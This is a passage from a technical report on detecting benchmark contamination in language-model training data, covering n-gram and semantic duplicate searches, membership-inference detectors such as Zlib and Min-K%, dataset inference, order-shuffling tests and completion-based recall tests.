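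The check is weaker evidence than it appears from the table. The first round of ANLI has only 14 clean items, so one more correct answer would raise the clean score by seven points. On PIQA, the model scored under 24% in the check, although guessing between the two options would yield 50% and FLAN's main result was about 81%. Whatever caused the low score, a difference of 0.4 points at that level is little evidence about the 81% result.

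Clean items may also be easier or harder than the rest, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. They are not always independent of the contaminated items either. Bordt and colleagues found that all the common benchmarks they examined contain near-identical questions, or questions whose text contains the answer to another, so a "clean" item may still have a closely related question in the corpus.

Wei and colleagues checked only the test data, which is the main gap for a fine-tuning study. Without also searching for the training examples, they could not tell how much of FLAN was already in the base model's pre-training data.

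A search should record which part of an example matched as well as how much of it. If the question matches without its answer, the model may have become familiar with the wording. Only a document containing both can have taught the model the answer to that question directly. Searching for the answer alone is useful when it is a worked solution, which can circulate without its question, but pointless when it is "yes" or "7". Even a complete match shows only that the model was exposed to the example, because later training may have erased the effect.

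### An audit of six million examples

N-gram matching is still the core of most checks. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (Chanda, Sureka and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing how much of each instruction task to include in fine-tuning, drawing on a pool of 309 tasks from collections such as FLAN, T0 and Tulu 3. In November 2026 the team published an audit that checked 6,072,160 examples from this pool against the six benchmarks they used for scoring.

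A search for exact copies, ignoring case, punctuation and prompt wrappers, found none. A second search, for shared 13-grams, found matches for fewer than 1% of the questions in five benchmarks, but for 275 of the 1,324 questions (20.8%) at the hardest level of MATH.

Chanda and colleagues rightly do not count these 275 cases as leaks, since two unrelated maths problems can easily share 13 tokens of a formula or of standard instructions. But they leave the cases unresolved, although 275 are few enough to read by hand. Any leaks could matter, because with the newest of their three base models and the larger training budget, their method leads the next best on this benchmark by 2.98 points, or about 40 questions. A leak would not necessarily favour their method, since the competing methods drew on the same pool, but the methods did not all select the same examples.

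Their audit also matches by meaning, to catch paraphrases and translations, but they report results only for the exact and 13-gram searches. For some benchmarks, chronology gives them a better argument. GPQA's questions date from November 2023, so they cannot be in the original T0 collection, released in 2021.

The audit covers only the fine-tuning pool, not the pre-training data of the Qwen and Llama models that Chanda and colleagues fine-tuned. It can show that fine-tuning did not introduce the test questions, but they may already have been in the pre-training data.

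### Searching by meaning

Spiesberger and colleagues carried out a search for semantic duplicates in the data for Olmo 3. One of the pairs they found shows why n-grams cannot do this. MBPP, the benchmark of short Python tasks, asks for a function that computes the volume of a sphere. Olmo 3's pre-training data contain a function in C for the same purpose, with different names and almost no words in common with the benchmark item. (The function is also wrong. In C, dividing the whole number 4 by 3 yields 1, so it leaves out a quarter of the volume.)

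They searched in two stages. An embedding model first converted each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The standard measure for two vectors *a* and *b* is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded a 1% random sample of the pre-training and mid-training data, along with all of the SFT, preference and RL data for Olmo 3 Instruct. Even with this sampling, the embedding took two days on eight H100 processors.

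Similarity alone can't identify duplicates, because two texts can share a topic without posing the same problem. Even among pairs with a similarity above 0.8, only 60% to 85% were duplicates. In the second stage, the language model Gemini 3 Flash therefore classified the candidates. It compared each problem in MBPP and CodeForces (a set of competitive programming tasks) with 100 candidates from each of five training datasets. A stronger model then checked the pairs that Gemini 3 Flash had accepted as duplicates.

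The search found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the 468 CodeForces problems. Spiesberger and colleagues then ran standard filters over the confirmed pairs to see how many each would have removed.

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| 13-gram overlap, as for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| 50-character match, as for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
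| Full Olmo 3 procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Full Claude Opus 4.5 procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These percentages slightly understate how well the filters work, because Ai2 had already filtered part of the data before the search and removed many of the duplicates that such methods can catch. The table still gives a good idea of how much contamination can remain in a corpus that a developer calls decontaminated.

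Spiesberger and colleagues regard their counts as lower bounds. On 190 pairs they labelled by hand, the first judge missed up to 30% of the duplicates in which the test problem is a special case of the training problem. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of non-duplicates.

The conclusion for MBPP is safe because about 40% of the sampled candidates were duplicates, many more than false alarms could explain. The CodeForces figure is less secure because the 1,150 confirmed pairs came from well over 100,000 candidates, so a false-alarm rate of just 1% could produce as many. The second judge was meant to remove such errors, but 190 hand-labelled pairs are too few to establish that the remaining rate is below 1%.

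Finding no duplicates in a random sample of the pre-training data is weak evidence that the full corpus contains none. If a corpus contains ten copies of an item, a 1% random sample misses all of them with a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. With 100 copies, the probability is still 37%. A researcher who can't embed the whole corpus should at least embed all of the mid-training data, which is much smaller and more likely to contain instruction datasets.

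The search also found that the RL data for Olmo 3 Instruct contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles on which Ai2 reports scores. For the larger puzzles, the share was at least 70%. A simple string search would have caught these copies. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during RL, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused this. That is plausible, but the score had already risen by about 10 points in the previous stage, and they found no copies in that stage's data. Ai2 has since corrected the dataset. The Olmo 3 base model never trained on these data, so the leak affects only studies that start from the Instruct version.

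### A broad definition of a duplicate

Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. This includes training problems that are more general than the test problem, and ones that have a different story but the same method. For CodeForces, a training problem only had to supply the main insight for a large part of the test problem. They sorted 2,350 of the pairs by type.

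| Relation to the test item | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Another programming or natural language | 1.9% | 8.9% |
| Complementary problem | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Only about a quarter of the CodeForces pairs are close restatements. Almost two thirds pose a different problem that the same algorithm solves, which many people would call ordinary practice material. A student who learns an algorithm from one exercise and uses it in an exam has not seen the exam. MBPP consists of beginner tasks, such as keeping the even numbers in a list, and a large corpus of code very likely contains them all. In this report's terms, the last type is task exposure, while the first two are test-split exposure. If a study combines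 both kinds of exposure in one percentage, readers can't tell how many test answers leaked.

### Training on the duplicates

To test whether semantic duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct on them. They split each benchmark in half and trained the model on copies or artificial duplicates of one half (the seen half), with worked solutions from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested the fine-tuned model on the original questions from both halves and, as controls, on other benchmarks they considered related. If scores rose on the unseen half but not on the controls, they called the result shallow generalization.

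The artificial duplicates of MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries that each contain a puzzle, kept the logic needed for the solution but told a new story. The ZebraLogic duplicates were paraphrased puzzles, or puzzles with the clues reordered or the categories replaced, for example colours with shapes.

| Benchmark (control) | Fine-tuning data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
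| MuSR (TrueDetective) | None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| | Duplicates with several changed details | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| | Similar texts that are not duplicates | – | 68.6% | 25.1% |
| ZebraLogic (ARC-Challenge) | None | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| | Paraphrased duplicates | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| | Duplicates with all three changes | 28.0% | 28.4% | 50.4% |
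| MBPP (HumanEval) | None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| | Duplicates with new Python solutions | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| | Similar texts that are not duplicates | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

The effect varied considerably by benchmark. On MuSR, training on either exact copies or semantic duplicates raised scores on both the seen and unseen halves by more than 20 points. On MBPP, exact copies helped mainly on the seen half, while semantic duplicates helped on both. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates had little effect or lowered scores, but the model had already seen about half of the puzzles during RL, so the "unseen" half was partly familiar.

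The controls are too weak to establish that the gains were shallow. The model scores 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing yields about 24%, so the test may be too hard to show an improvement in solving mysteries. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions and has little to do with logic puzzles. The score on HumanEval, the best-matched control of the three, rose by almost 12 points after training on semantic duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge all these problems and recommend choosing a control on which the model already scores well above chance.

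A simpler explanation for the MuSR result is also possible, since training on 125 worked examples of a task usually makes a model better at it. The quality of the solutions also mattered. In a shorter run on exact copies, accuracy reached 87.1% with solutions from Claude Opus 4.5 and 82.5% with solutions from the weaker GPT-4.1 mini. Isolating the effect of duplication would require comparing these models with one trained on the same number of new mysteries that duplicate no test item. The similar texts in the table can't serve as that comparison because the search found nothing resembling a MuSR mystery in the post-training data or the pre-training sample.

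Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a proportion of duplicates they consider realistic. About 40% of the top 0.1% of matches for an MBPP problem were duplicates, which gives 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004, or four duplicates per 10,000 training examples. They fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary SFT examples, then repeated the training after replacing 500 of those examples with MuSR duplicates, four for each of the 125 seen mysteries. The table gives the accuracy on the unseen mysteries after ten passes through the data.

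| Base model | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

The gains of 10 to 11 points are statistically significant for all three models. But Olmo 3 had no gain after five passes, and part of its later gap arose because the model trained on clean data got worse.

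The duplication rate is realistic only in a narrow sense, because it comes from easy programming tasks and the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR. Duplicating every seen item at this rate also makes murder mysteries 5% of the training data, while the clean data contain none. The experiment therefore shows that a modest share of closely related examples in the fine-tuning data can raise a benchmark score by 10 points, even when none of them copies a tested question. It does not show whether those examples had to be duplicates of other test items, or whether any 500 murder mysteries with good solutions would have had the same effect.

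## If the corpus is closed, can the model's probabilities reveal what it saw?

A model's probabilities can sometimes reveal what it saw, but seldom whether it saw a particular example. A model usually assigns slightly higher probability to text from its training data than to similar text that was not in it. For some heavily used mathematics problems, the difference is large enough to separate the two almost perfectly, but for chat data and ordinary web pages it is small. Tests on a whole dataset combine many of these small differences, but their results are also affected by any other difference between the dataset and the comparison text.

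### Measuring how much a text surprises the model

Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Researchers call texts in the training data members and all others non-members. Most methods need the probability the model gives each token of the text. Anyone can get these probabilities from a model with public weights, such as Qwen2.5, even if the developer keeps the corpus private, but not from a chat service that returns only text.

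Training raises the probability of each token in the training text, given the tokens before it. If pᵢ is that probability for token *i* in a text of *n* tokens, the average loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

and a low value suggests a member. But a text can also have a low loss because it is easy to predict, like a list of the days of the week. Several other scores try to correct for this.

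Take the answer to the bakery problem from the previous section, "It sold 72 loaves.", with invented probabilities.

| Token | Probability | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| It | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| sold | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| 72 | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| loaves | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| . | 0.9 | 0.11 |

The average loss is 3.55 / 5 = 0.71.

The Zlib score divides this by the length of the text after compression with zlib, a common compression program:

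Zlib = L / (compressed length in bytes)

Repetitive text is easy to predict, but it also compresses to few bytes, which pushes its score back up. The example compresses to 26 bytes, so its score is 0.027. Since the divisor grows with text length, long texts tend to get low scores whether or not the model has seen them. A fair comparison therefore needs texts of similar length.

Min-K% averages −ln p over the *k*% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. The reasoning is that a new text will probably contain a few words to which the model assigns very low probability. With *k* = 20, only one of the five tokens counts, the number 72, and the score is 2.30.

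Min-K%++ also takes into account what else the model expected at each point:

zᵢ = (ln pᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of ln p over the whole vocabulary at that position, weighted by the model's own probabilities. The score is the average of z over the *k*% of tokens with the lowest values, and a high score suggests that the text was in the training data. Suppose the model gave 24 a probability of 0.7, 48 a probability of 0.2 and 72 a probability of 0.1. Then for 72, μ = −0.80, σ = 0.70 and z = −2.1, so 72 was an unlikely choice. If the model had given many numbers about the same probability, 0.1 would be typical and z would be near zero.

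The remaining approach compares the model with a reference model, often a smaller one from the same family:

reference score = L(model) − L(reference model)

A difficult text should have a high loss under both models, but the smaller one has probably memorized less. If the smaller model gives 72 a probability of only 0.02 and matches the larger model on the other tokens, its loss is 1.03 and the score is −0.32. The larger model may have memorized the answer, or it may just be better at arithmetic.

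To interpret any of these numbers, a researcher needs the scores of comparable texts that the model was definitely not trained on. Researchers usually measure a detector by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random text from the training data as more likely to have been in that data than a random text from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

### Scoring an instruction dataset

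With an instruction dataset, it is usually best to score only the answer, with the instruction in front of it. If the answer has *m* tokens, a₁ to aₘ, its loss is

L(answer | instruction) = −(ln p(a₁ | instruction) + … + ln p(aₘ | instruction, a₁ … aₘ₋₁)) / m

This keeps the template from affecting the score. A model trained on thousands of examples of "Please solve the following math problem" will assign those words high probability even when the problem that follows is new.

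Many FLAN answers are a single word, such as "yes", which is too short to score, so a researcher can score a longer field instead. For the ANLI item about Joey Heindle, this could be the hypothesis, with the biography as context. A low loss would suggest that the pre-training data contained the item's wording, but not that it contained the label.

The model may have trained on any of several wordings, so it makes sense to try several templates, as well as the bare fields, and keep the lowest loss. The comparison texts need the same treatment, because the lowest of ten losses is never above their average, even for a text the model has not seen.

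The test should use the base model, because after the experiment's own fine-tuning the model will have seen every training example. A chat model is a poor substitute. *MIA-Tuner* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing detectors did noticeably worse on models tuned to follow instructions, and suggests that such tuning makes models forget some of their pre-training data. Later RL training can also weaken the signal. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), detectors' AUC fell towards chance after RL was applied to models that had been fine-tuned on benchmark questions.

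### Why early results looked so good

Testing a detector requires texts known to be in the training corpus (members) and texts known to be absent from it (non-members). When a developer does not publish the corpus, the easiest way to sort texts is by date. WikiMIA, a widely used test set, takes Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and pages from 2023 onwards as non-members. The training data of any model trained between those dates probably includes the first group and cannot include the second.

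But the members and non-members also differ in topic. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to separate them without using a language model. At a false-positive rate (the share of non-members wrongly flagged) of 5%, looking for dates in the text identified 52.3% of the members, and a simple classifier based on which words each text contained identified 94.7%. The best published detector, which had access to a model's probabilities, identified 43.2%.

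They found the same fault in seven other test sets, including some whose designers had tried to avoid it.

| Test set | Measure | Best published detector | Without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia pages) | Members found at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (book excerpts) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Project Gutenberg (old books) | Members found at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
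| arXiv (papers from consecutive months) | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The Gutenberg set contains only books first published between 1850 and 1910, so members and non-members have matching publication dates. However, the non-members were added to the online library later, after it had changed the text at the start of its files, such as by replacing links ending in ".htm" with ones ending in ".html". In the arXiv set, the gap between members and non-members is only one month, but papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a tag for submissions to a particular conference.

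A high score on these test sets is no evidence that a detector works if a program with no access to the model can score higher. The published detectors may still have picked up something about membership. Das and colleagues trained their word classifiers on part of each test set, an advantage that most of the detectors did not have.

The same mistake is easy to make with instruction data. Suppose a researcher compares a model's loss on FLAN with its loss on an instruction dataset too recent for the model to have seen. Many newer datasets, unlike FLAN, contain long answers written by language models, so the losses would differ even if the model had seen neither dataset.

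Das and colleagues recommend testing detectors on corpora that were randomly split before training, such as the Pile, which has an official test set. Where this is impossible, they recommend comparing every detector with a strong classifier that doesn't use the model. A researcher can run that check on any pair of datasets in a few minutes. If the classifier can tell the datasets apart, a difference in loss between them is not good evidence of exposure.

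### A test with matched texts

*OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) built a much fairer test from OLMo 2's published training data, using nine types of data from pre-training, mid-training and post-training.

For each type, Shi and colleagues looked for non-members from the same source. Some came from held-out files, and others from the part of a source that Ai2 had left out. If Ai2 had kept only documents above a certain quality score, they took non-members from just below the threshold and members from just above it. They searched the complete training data of each model and rejected any non-member with a 13-gram overlap of 20% or more.

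They then chose members to match the non-members, starting from a random selection. A program proposed ten million swaps between chosen and unchosen texts and mostly kept those that made the two groups' vocabulary more alike. It also matched dates where they were available. Both groups had the same number of texts and almost the same number of tokens, about 217,000 for each type of data. After matching, a word classifier like the one that separated the WikiMIA groups did no better than guessing, with an average AUC between 0.48 and 0.52 on every type of data.

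Shi and colleagues tested 18 detectors on OLMo 2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The table lists some that need no training. Each figure is an average over the four models and three stages.

| Detector | AUC | Members found at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Zlib | 0.68 | 28% |
| DC-PDD (adjusts for how common each token is in general) | 0.67 | 26% |
| Min-K% | 0.66 | 26% |
| Average loss | 0.65 | 25% |
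| Min-K%++ | 0.56 | 12% |

No other detector did better than Zlib, which dates from 2021 and is one of the simplest. Prompt-based detectors, which rely on the model's answers, had an average AUC of 0.49. Shi and colleagues left out detectors that need a separate reference model, so the results do not show how well those detectors work.

The experiment tested only instruction-tuned versions of the four models. Detection of pre-training and mid-training data might work better on the base models.

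### Mathematics problems and chat data

The results behind this average differ greatly between types of data. The following figures are averages over the eight detectors with an overall AUC of at least 0.60.

| Data | Training stage | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K problems | Mid-training | 0.88 |
| GSM8K problems, preceded by worked examples | RL | 0.90 |
| MATH problems, preceded by worked examples | RL | 0.74 |
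| WildChat (conversations with a chatbot) | SFT | 0.62 |
| Aya (instructions in many languages) | SFT | 0.59 |
| Pairs of better and worse answers to WildChat prompts | Preference training | 0.50 |
| Questions and answers from Stack Overflow | Mid-training | 0.61 |
| Web pages | Pre-training | 0.62 |
| Scientific papers | Pre-training | 0.50 |

GSM8K was also highly detectable in Olmo 3. The five best detectors had AUCs of 0.95 to 1.00 on the instruction-tuned 7B and 32B models.

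Shi and colleagues conclude that the type of data matters more than the stage of training, and that data from purpose-built mathematics datasets are unusually easy to detect. Web pages about mathematics were harder to detect, reaching only 0.57. They ruled out repetition as the explanation because the web pages occurred an average of nine times in the training data, compared with only 1.5 times for the MATH examples.

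That comparison is less convincing because the counts miss other versions of the same problem. The counts are 1.25 occurrences for the GSM8K examples used in RL and six for those in mid-training, but both sets come from the same training split, so the lower figure cannot include the mid-training copies. RL also trains the model on its own answers, not on the text of the problem, so the high AUC for the RL examples probably comes largely from mid-training. OLMo 2's mid-training data also included rewritten versions of the GSM8K training examples, so the models may have been trained on more versions of each problem than the counts suggest.

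The results for different model sizes fit this explanation too. Ai2 built the three larger models by averaging the weights from several mid-training runs.

| Model | Passes through GSM8K in mid-training | Zlib AUC on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | One run with one pass | 0.76 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Three runs with one pass each | 0.89 |
| OLMo 2 13B | Three runs with two passes, one with four | 0.99 |
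| OLMo 2 32B | Three runs with two passes, one with four | 0.99 |

Model size probably matters too, because AUC rose from 1B to 7B without any increase in passes per run. But when AUC jumped at 13B, the number of passes had also doubled, and AUC rose no further at 32B, which had the same number of passes as 13B. A researcher should therefore not expect an AUC of 0.99 for a mathematics dataset that a model saw only once.

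The results omit FLAN. Shi and colleagues had enough members and non-members from it, but could not match the two groups on both the number of texts and the total number of tokens, even after relaxing the permitted difference from 250 tokens to 1,000. FLAN is the best-documented case of an instruction dataset in pre-training, so that case has no reliable detection figure. It might be as easy to detect as GSM8K or as hard as Aya, and detectability could well vary from task to task.

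### The effect of a poor comparison set

Shi and colleagues also tested the effect of less careful matching by keeping the same non-members and choosing new members at random, matching only the number of texts and tokens. For web pages about mathematics, the new members were on average eight years older than the non-members.

On these pages, with the same models, the AUC of average loss rose by 0.29, to about 0.82, while that of Zlib fell by 0.31, to about 0.28. The AUC of EM-MIA, a detector that improves its scores over several rounds, changed most, rising from 0.55 to about 0.97. A researcher who relied on this comparison set would wrongly conclude that EM-MIA is almost perfect and that Zlib is worse than guessing.

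Mismatched texts significantly affected every detector in this comparison on at least three of the seven types of data. The direction of the effect varied, so a result cannot be corrected by assuming that the mismatch always inflates it.

Even in a well-matched test, a detector can rank texts backwards. ReCaLL, another detector, measures how a text's loss changes when it follows a passage the model has not seen, which is supposed to disrupt the model's memory of texts it was trained on. On GSM8K, its AUC was only 0.10, meaning it ranked a seen problem below an unseen one about nine times out of ten. Shi and colleagues explain that a GSM8K problem placed before another serves as a worked example, which helped the model most on the problems it already knew. Reversing the scores would have made the detector very good, but a researcher without access to the corpus would have no way to know that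 they needed reversing.

### Detectors that have to be trained

Some methods train on texts whose membership is already known. In MIA-Tuner, Fu and colleagues leave the model's weights alone and learn a soft prompt, a short series of vectors that goes in front of the text. For a chat model, they train this prompt until the model answers "Yes" for members and "No" for non-members. The score is the ratio of the two probabilities:

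score = p(Yes) / p(No)

Base models cannot reliably answer such a question, so for them the training instead widens the gap in loss between members and non-members.

Fu and colleagues report that their method raised AUC from about 0.7 to 0.9. They tested it on WikiMIA and a newer set with non-members from after March 2024. Both sets divide texts by date, so a soft prompt trained on them could learn to recognize recent events. On the matched texts, Shi and colleagues measured an AUC of only 0.55 when they trained the method on the same type of data as the test, and 0.49 when they trained it on the other types.

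Part of the difference may come from having few training examples, since the matched set provided only about ten members and ten non-members for some types of data. Shi and colleagues gave more examples to a different detector, a trained version of CAMIA, which looks at how the loss changes through a text. Using up to half the data raised its AUC by 0.04 to 0.06. They did not repeat this with MIA-Tuner.

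Fine-tuned Score Deviation (FSD) works the other way round. A researcher briefly fine-tunes the model on texts that it has definitely not seen, and then measures how much the score of each suspect text has changed:

FSD = score before fine-tuning − score after fine-tuning

FSD assumes that fine-tuning on unseen texts will make other unseen texts of the same kind more predictable but will barely affect members, which the model already knows. It needs no examples of members, which would suit fine-tuning research, but on matched texts it lowered the average AUC of every score it was combined with, by 0.01 for average loss, 0.04 for Zlib and 0.08 for Min-K%.

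The trained version of CAMIA had the highest AUC in this group, 0.68, the same as Zlib's. Its AUC fell to 0.61 on types of data it had not trained on.

### What a flagged example is worth

At a false-positive rate of 5%, Zlib found 28% of the members on average. The number of flagged examples that the model has really seen depends on how many members are in the set being tested.

| Members among the 1,000 | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
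|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1%) | 3 | 50 | 5% |
| 100 (10%) | 28 | 45 | 38% |
| 500 (50%) | 140 | 25 | 85% |

In general, if π is the share of members, then

share of correct flags = 0.28π / (0.28π + 0.05(1 − π))

If the model saw one example in ten, most of the detector's flags are wrong. A flag makes it 95% likely that the model saw an example only if the researcher already considered this 77% likely. The absence of a flag is even weaker evidence, because the detector misses 72% of the examples the model saw. For pre-training data alone, it misses 87%. Deleting the flagged examples from a dataset would therefore leave most of the examples the model had seen and remove many it had not.

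Detection works better for the dataset as a whole. If the model has seen none of the 1,000 examples, the detector will flag about 50, and random variation should keep the number between about 36 and 64. If the model has seen all of them, the detector will flag about 280. Even if the model has seen only 300, the detector should flag about 119, far more than chance would produce.

But a larger dataset only reduces random error. If the researcher set the threshold using comparison texts that were harder to predict than the dataset, the detector might flag 280 of the 1,000 examples even though the model had seen none. Adding more examples would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

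### Dataset inference

Dataset inference turns this idea into a formal test. The version in *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) is meant for copyright disputes, such as when a writer suspects that a company trained a model on her books. A trusted third party with access to the model's probabilities checks the claim.

The test needs the suspect texts and a set of similar texts that the model cannot have seen, such as the writer's unpublished drafts. It calculates many membership scores for each text and uses part of each set to find the combination of scores that best separates the two. It then applies this combination to the remaining texts and checks whether the two sets still differ by more than chance would explain.

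The result is valid only if a model that had seen neither set would give both similar scores. This is hard to achieve even under favourable conditions. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025), researchers collected blog posts by one author on related topics, divided them at random and fine-tuned a model on one part. The test still wrongly indicated that the model had trained on posts it had never seen. The two sets differed, but too slightly for classifiers like those of Das and colleagues to tell them apart easily, so passing that check does not guarantee that dataset inference will be reliable.

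A further problem is that public instruction datasets come with no unpublished drafts. A dataset's test split can replace them only if the model hasn't seen it, and a crawler or developer that collected the training split may well have collected the test split too. If the model has seen both, their scores will be similar and comparing them won't reveal the contamination.

The study of blog posts proposes generating the comparison texts with a language model. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested both this version and the original. The original worked in a controlled setting but became unreliable on real benchmarks, perhaps because their splits were not similar enough. With generated texts, on samples the size of a benchmark, the difference between real and artificial writing affected the results more than any trace of memorization did. Across all the paper's methods and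 tests, just over 60% of the verdicts were correct, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Dataset inference also works only if the individual scores contain some information. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) cites a theoretical result that membership inference approaches random guessing as the training set grows. It proposes a method that needs only the model's written output, but the method fails if the model trained on less than half of the dataset. Developers often train on only a sample of a dataset, as Ai2 did with FLAN for Olmo 3.

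*STAMP Your Content* (2025) avoids having to find similar texts by creating them in advance. The dataset's creator generates several reworded versions of each document, publishes one and keeps the others private. If a model consistently assigns higher probability to the public wording than to the private ones, it has probably trained on the public version. All versions have the same content, so differences in topic and date cancel out. In one experiment, the researchers added four benchmarks to a corpus of 6.7 billion tokens. Each appeared only once and made up less than 0.001% of the total, but the test still detected them. The method suits anyone about to release an instruction dataset, but it can't help with FLAN, which was published without private versions.

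### Testing the order of the examples

Another test, from *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023), needs no comparison texts. A model that trained on a dataset's public file may have learned the order of its examples, so the test compares the probability of the whole dataset in that order with its probability after shuffling.

Suppose a researcher shuffles the examples 99 times, and the model assigns the original order a higher probability than every shuffled one. If the model had never seen the file and the original order was arbitrary, each of the 100 versions would be equally likely to rank first, so the chance of this result would be 1 in 100. All the versions contain the same examples, so their topic, date and style cannot affect the result.

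Oren and colleagues detected contamination in a model with only 1.4 billion parameters, using test sets of 1,000 examples that appeared just a few times in the training data. They found little evidence of widespread contamination in four popular public models.

The test can detect only copies that kept the original order, so it suits a benchmark file that a crawler picked up by accident much better than instruction data that a developer added on purpose. For example, the FLAN data in OLMo 2's mid-training pool consist of 57.3 million separate documents averaging about 300 tokens, and Ai2 trained on the mix in random order. The test would almost certainly miss this exposure because the original order of the examples was lost.

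The test can also give a false alarm if the dataset's original order was not arbitrary. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to benchmarks in many languages and reported contamination in every model it checked except the base version of Gemma. One flagged benchmark was XQuAD, a reading test that lists questions about the same passage consecutively. A model could give this order a higher probability than a shuffled one without having seen the file, because each question helps it predict the next. The test also flagged the instruction-tuned version of Gemma but not the base version, so either the benchmarks entered during fine-tuning or at least one of the two results is wrong.

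## Can a model's answers reveal that it has seen a dataset?

A model that reproduces a detail nobody could guess has almost certainly seen the text. But models cannot reproduce most of what they were trained on, so a model's failure to recall an item is only weak evidence that it never saw it. These tests need only the text a model writes, so they also work on chat services that don't provide token probabilities.

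### Finishing an item with the dataset named

The most direct test is to give the model the start of an item and ask for the rest, as Wu and colleagues did with MATH-500. *Time Travel in LLMs* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) also names the dataset and split in the request, which it calls guided instruction.

One of their prompts uses WNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence may or may not follow from the first. They name the dataset and its validation split, give Sentence 1 and the label (entailment), and ask the model to finish Sentence 2 exactly as it appears in the dataset. Sentence 1 is about a dog that chases a cat up a tree, and ends "It waited at the top." GPT-4 answered "The cat waited at the top", which matches the dataset exactly. When the prompt left out the dataset's name, GPT-4 wrote a longer sentence of its own.

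Golchin and Surdeanu test ten random items from each split. They call the split contaminated if the model reproduces at least one item exactly or two almost exactly. By this rule, GPT-4 had seen test or validation items from WNLI, AG News (news stories sorted by topic) and XSum (one-sentence news summaries).

Golchin and Surdeanu had GPT-4 judge whether models' completions matched the original dataset items, and it agreed with human experts for 27 of 28 combinations of model and split. But the experts applied the same rule to the same completions, so this agreement shows only that GPT-4 can recognize a match, not that the test detects real exposure. In a more informative experiment, they trained GPT-3.5 on parts of three datasets for which it had shown no sign of earlier exposure, and it then reproduced at least one item from each.

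The WNLI example also shows how an exact match can mislead. The second sentence in a WNLI pair typically repeats part of the first with a noun in place of a pronoun. A model that knows this format can produce an exact match by replacing "it" with "the cat", even if it hasn't seen the pair. Naming the dataset brought GPT-3.5's WNLI completions significantly closer to the originals, but the experts found too few matches to call either split contaminated. The name may have led the model to use the format, which would be task exposure rather than recall of the items.

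### Guessing a hidden answer option

*Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (Deng et al., 2023) proposed TS-Guessing (testset slot guessing), a test for multiple-choice questions. The prompt hides one of the wrong options and asks the model to fill it in.

For example, a question in ARC-Challenge, a school science benchmark, asks which statement best describes the Sun's effect on the oceans. The correct option is that the Sun influences the formation of waves. The wrong ones are that it creates water particles, that its rays bring organisms to the surface, and that it provides minerals. A tester could show a model the question and the first three options and ask for the fourth, "The Sun provides minerals." A good student could work out the correct answer, but knowing science wouldn't help them guess this wrong one.

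Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, ran this test on 14 instruction-tuned models. They scored each guess by the longest sequence of words it shares with the hidden option in the same order, even if other words come between them:

ROUGE-L F1 = 2 × (words in the shared sequence) ÷ (words in the guess + words in the hidden option)

An exact match scores 1. They treated a benchmark score above 0.4 as a sign of contamination.

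| Model | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
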